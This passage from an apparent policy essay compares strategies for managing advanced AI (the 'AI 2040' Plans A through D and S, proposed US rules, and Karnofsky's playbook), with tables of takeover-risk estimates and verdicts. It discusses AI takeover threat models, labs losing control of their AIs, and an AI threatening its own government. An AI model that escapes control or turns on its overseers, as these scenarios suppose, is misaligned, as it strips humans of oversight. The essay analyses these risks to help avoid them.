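The leader might accept a mutually enforced tie because its own AI threatens it. Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them and aren't much help to a president who wants to become a dictator. China might accept because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, such a tie is better for China than a race it is losing.

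Under Plan A, a country could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it would have to cheat. Astral Codex Ten reports that inspectors could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips. The planners calculate that a country secretly using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then.

That calculation would fail if someone found a much more efficient way to build AI. When the AI Futures Project and its readers discussed the plan, one commenter argued that researchers would probably find a method that works on modest hardware, and that governments should therefore restrict the spread of AI research instead of publishing it. Another replied that secrecy wouldn't save the agreement either, because if only the American and Chinese governments had such a method, each could run it without the other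 knowing. The agreement's chances depend largely on whether better algorithms come mainly from large experiments, which inspectors could see, or from ideas that need little compute. Plan A favors progress through bigger data centers because they can be shut down later, unlike a published idea.

If the deal collapsed, the new race could be worse than the old one. Kokotajlo says the world might by then have 10 or 100 times as much compute, so research would accelerate faster. The planners propose building new data centers where the other side could easily seize or destroy them, so that whoever broke the agreement would lose that compute. China would put its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia.

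In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that inspection can show whether states are complying but can't give them a reason to keep complying as technology, leaders and relative power change. The two sides would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring devices and each other's first declarations. According to Friedman, the project concedes in its assessment that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet and that core work on them is behind schedule or hasn't started.

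The history of arms control supports this objection only partly. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. An AI agreement would need to last about as long as the START treaties. In effect, Plan A depends on a durable treaty instead of a durable lead.

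### The other plans in *AI 2040*

The table compares Plan A with several other courses the United States could take, using estimates by the scenario's authors. "Takeoff" means the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that could take over the world. The takeoff lengths and the chances of a good result are Lifland's median estimates, which assume somebody tries the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of the chance that each plan will actually happen.

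| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown by the United States and China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: a US-led coalition sabotages China's AI and spends the lead on safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: American regulation, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
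| C: the leading lab spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: a race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The numbers are careful guesses by people who favor one of the options. The authors' estimates for the same plan also differ widely. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover in Plan C at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo and lead author Thomas Larsen put it at about 70 percent. Rodriguez and Cox report slightly higher odds, 5 to 20 percent, that Plan A or something like it will happen. Kokotajlo adds that Plan A would still carry a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

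Under Plan D, which the authors expect if nobody chooses another plan, labs spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety and otherwise race. They call this "atrocious" because they expect the labs to lose control of their AIs. They also fear that a president or chief executive could use obedient superintelligence to become a dictator, and that frightened rivals could start a world war.

In Plan C the leading lab slows down for at least a month, with no regulation to make the others do the same. The plan relies on a smaller version of the lead that the classic stories assume. A lab with a two-month lead can slow down for a month and stay ahead, but in the scenario its competitors soon catch up, China closes in, and the lab starts again. Lifland estimates that Plan C lengthens takeoff by only about five weeks compared with Plan D, yet raises the chance of avoiding an AI takeover from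 25 to 40 percent. The extra weeks seem unlikely to explain the whole increase. Presumably the plan also assumes a leading lab that cares more about safety and uses its resources better.

Plan B assumes that a country, rather than a single lab, can gain a decisive lead. The American government merges the leading labs into one project, so its nearest rival is China rather than another American lab. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh gives an earlier definition of this plan, in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year and then uses it for automated alignment research. The present lead is too short for that, so the coalition slows China down with cyberattacks or physical attacks.

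Marsh sees no good way to end such a race. The United States could build a decisive strategic advantage and impose its will on everyone else, or hand control to AIs that it might not be able to trust. China could see either coming and escalate towards war. The two countries could still make a deal, but years of hostile chip production would make it harder to verify. *AI 2040* also warns that a government might carry out the sabotage and then skip the slowdown. In Plan B, durability fails first, because the leader's efforts to hold on to its lead give its rival more reason to attack.

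Plan S halts frontier AI worldwide for at least several years. The AI Futures Project says this might even be better than Plan A. It recommends Plan A because it expects a complete halt to break down within a decade or so, and safety researchers would have learned less by then without more capable AIs to study. Anyone who thinks alignment will take many decades, or that a simple ban is easier to enforce than a complicated limit, has good reason to prefer Plan S.

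A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the comparison also omits a plain government takeover of the AI companies. The reader doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands while negotiating with China. Plan B includes such a takeover, but the United States could combine one with any of the other plans.

### Starting with American companies

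Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he may have been wrong to have nothing important happen in the scenario until the United States and China reach a deal. He now thinks serious American regulation could come first and would make a deal more likely. This version begins much like Plan C+ and would ideally turn into Plan A.

In August the AI Futures Project suggested four kinds of rules for American companies.

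- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones.
- Minimum shares of compute for serving customers (perhaps 70 percent) and for safety research that the company publishes (perhaps 25 percent), which would leave about 5 percent for making AI more capable.
- A ban on using a model for AI research until at least nine months after its training ends.
- A limit on the risk that each company may create, as estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees.

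The nine-month rule would do the most to stop a short lead from compounding. Competing labs would do their research with nine-month-old models, so if they were two months apart, the leader's research model would be only slightly better than the follower's. The public would also get new models before the labs could use them for AI research, which would reverse the recent trend at the leading labs.

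The rule on published research addresses the risk that companies could present capabilities research as safety research, since regulators would find it hard to tell the two apart. A company that had to publish its results would pay the full cost of such research but share the benefits with its competitors. Publication would also help others catch poor work by AI assistants, although some safety research would be less useful if it had to leave out a company's secret methods.

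None of this would make an American-only plan safe. In an illustration from the AI Futures Project, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. A good system of risk limits might reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, a 40 percent risk comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month.

If the risks are independent, three companies that each create a 1 percent risk every month reach a 40 percent total in about 17 months. That is slightly less than the 18 months the example allows for the main part of a takeoff at full speed. To stretch the takeoff to three years without exceeding 40 percent, each company's limit would have to be below half a percent a month. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if it lowers the monthly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the takeoff.

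Their lead over China would let American companies jointly delay for perhaps 7 to 14 months, far less than the many years Lifland thinks they need. Any longer delay would require an agreement with China. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying such an agreement.

### Karnofsky's stories

Karnofsky's success stories from the early 2020s depend less on who is ahead than on whether the people in charge make good decisions. He described a "playbook" rather than a plan, a set of measures that each help a little if they partly succeed and a lot if they fully succeed. He thought people had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if they did little more than they were already doing.

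In his picture, some developers first build AIs of about human level that are powerful but safe, which he thought might be easy or extremely hard. They then have to stop everyone else from deploying dangerous ones. Cautious developers team up, use their AIs to do safety research and find evidence of danger, and persuade or pressure others to join them. In time they outnumber the incautious ones. A small lead for this group could grow into a large one, but no single project has to win and nobody has to perform a pivotal act.

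Four measures support this: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, better security, and at least one successful but careful lab. The careful lab doesn't need to be first. It can earn money for safety research, develop practices that others copy, and avoid speeding up the race by releasing nothing more advanced than its competitors already have. If it gets several months ahead, it can use the time to do a lot of automated alignment research. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns a large stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

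Since then, labs have adopted voluntary safety standards, as he hoped, and OpenAI has copied Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. But the standards weakened when competitors were close. Anthropic is the most obvious example of his careful lab, though by late November 2026 its public model led at least one major index, so it was no longer avoiding a faster race in the way he described.

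One reader objected that even aligned AIs might be better at speeding up capabilities research than at the research and coordination needed to keep later systems safe. If so, cautious developers would gain less from their AIs than Karnofsky expected.

He also suggested that the United States could impose safety standards on other countries through threats, sanctions or even cyberwarfare. Such coercion begins to resemble Plan B, because it also needs a durable lead and risks escalation. His milder measures can reduce the risk even if the leading lab is only weeks ahead, which makes his approach more robust than any of Dai's stories, but nobody knows whether they would reduce it enough.

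### Verdicts on each story and plan

The evidence for these verdicts is mainly measured leads and the labs' own conduct. Claims about how long alignment will take, how fast takeoff will be and whether a treaty would last still rest on argument.

| Story or plan | Lead needed | What fails first | Possible substitute | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Probably years | Size | Handing some power to AIs after a long agreement | Evidence on today's leads; argument on fast takeoff |
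| Pivotal Tool | Enough to check the AI, act and keep rivals stopped | Size, then durability | A verified halt to training | Evidence on today's leads; argument on fast takeoff |
| Corrigible Contender | None | Spendability, since costly safety measures mean falling behind | Equal rules for all, or very cheap alignment | Evidence that labs are close; argument on the cost of safety |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | None | The agreement, which doesn't exist yet | Separate national rules at first | Evidence that no agreement exists; argument on whether one would last |
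| Research Assistant | Small at first, then growing | Spendability | More time and published safety research | Mostly argument; some evidence that AI researchers' work needs checking |
| Plan A | None | Durability of the agreement | American rules first | Argument, with mixed precedents from arms control |
| Plan B | At least a year over China | Durability | A deal before the race escalates | Argument |
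| Plan C+ or American rules first | Several months over China | Size | A later agreement with China | Evidence on the lead; argument on the time needed |
| Plan C | At least a month over the nearest lab | Size | Rules for every American lab | Evidence on the lead; argument on the time needed |
| Plan D | None to start the race | Spendability, since nobody slows down | Any of the other plans | Argument |
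| Plan S | None | Durability of the ban | Plan A's limited progress | Argument |
| Karnofsky's playbook | Helpful but not essential | Spendability, since promises weaken under competition | Binding standards | Evidence on promises; argument on whether partial success is enough |
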